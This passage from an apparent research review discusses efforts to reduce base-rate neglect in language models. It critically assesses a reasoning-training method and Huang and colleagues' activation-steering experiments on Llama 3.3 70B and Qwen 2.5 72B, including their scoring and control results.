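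For one of the models, the researchers also measured how far its reasoning appealed to what is typical or likely in advance. The average score was 0.59 before training, 0.53 after training on correctness alone and 0.72 after the full method. The drop suggests that rewarding only correct answers can make a model mention priors less. But a language model assigned the scores, and they measure whether the reasoning mentions a prior, not whether the prior is accurate or weighted correctly. Hedging and the number of alternatives considered also increased, so the model may just have become more thorough. The reward for covering the evidence could even lead a model to neglect base rates, since a rare explanation that fits every detail earns more reward than a common one that leaves a detail unexplained.

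Huang and colleagues tried activation steering, which needs no training and changes a model's internal activations while it runs. They subtracted a direction associated with biased answers. On judgment problems, this reduced the share of biased answers by 27.9%, averaged over Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Qwen's average score on 25 other benchmarks fell by 19 points, while Llama's hardly changed. Random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better, so most of the effect had little to do with the bias the learned directions were meant to represent.

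The learned direction for judgment problems may also be the wrong one for base rates. Huang and colleagues computed it from pairs of prompts. The prompt meant to be biased described similar past cases as often a reliable guide, and the corrected one stated that they "do not reliably predict future performance". That advice is sensible for a misleading anecdote, but a base rate summarizes similar past cases, so steering a grader away from relying on them could make it neglect the base rate more.
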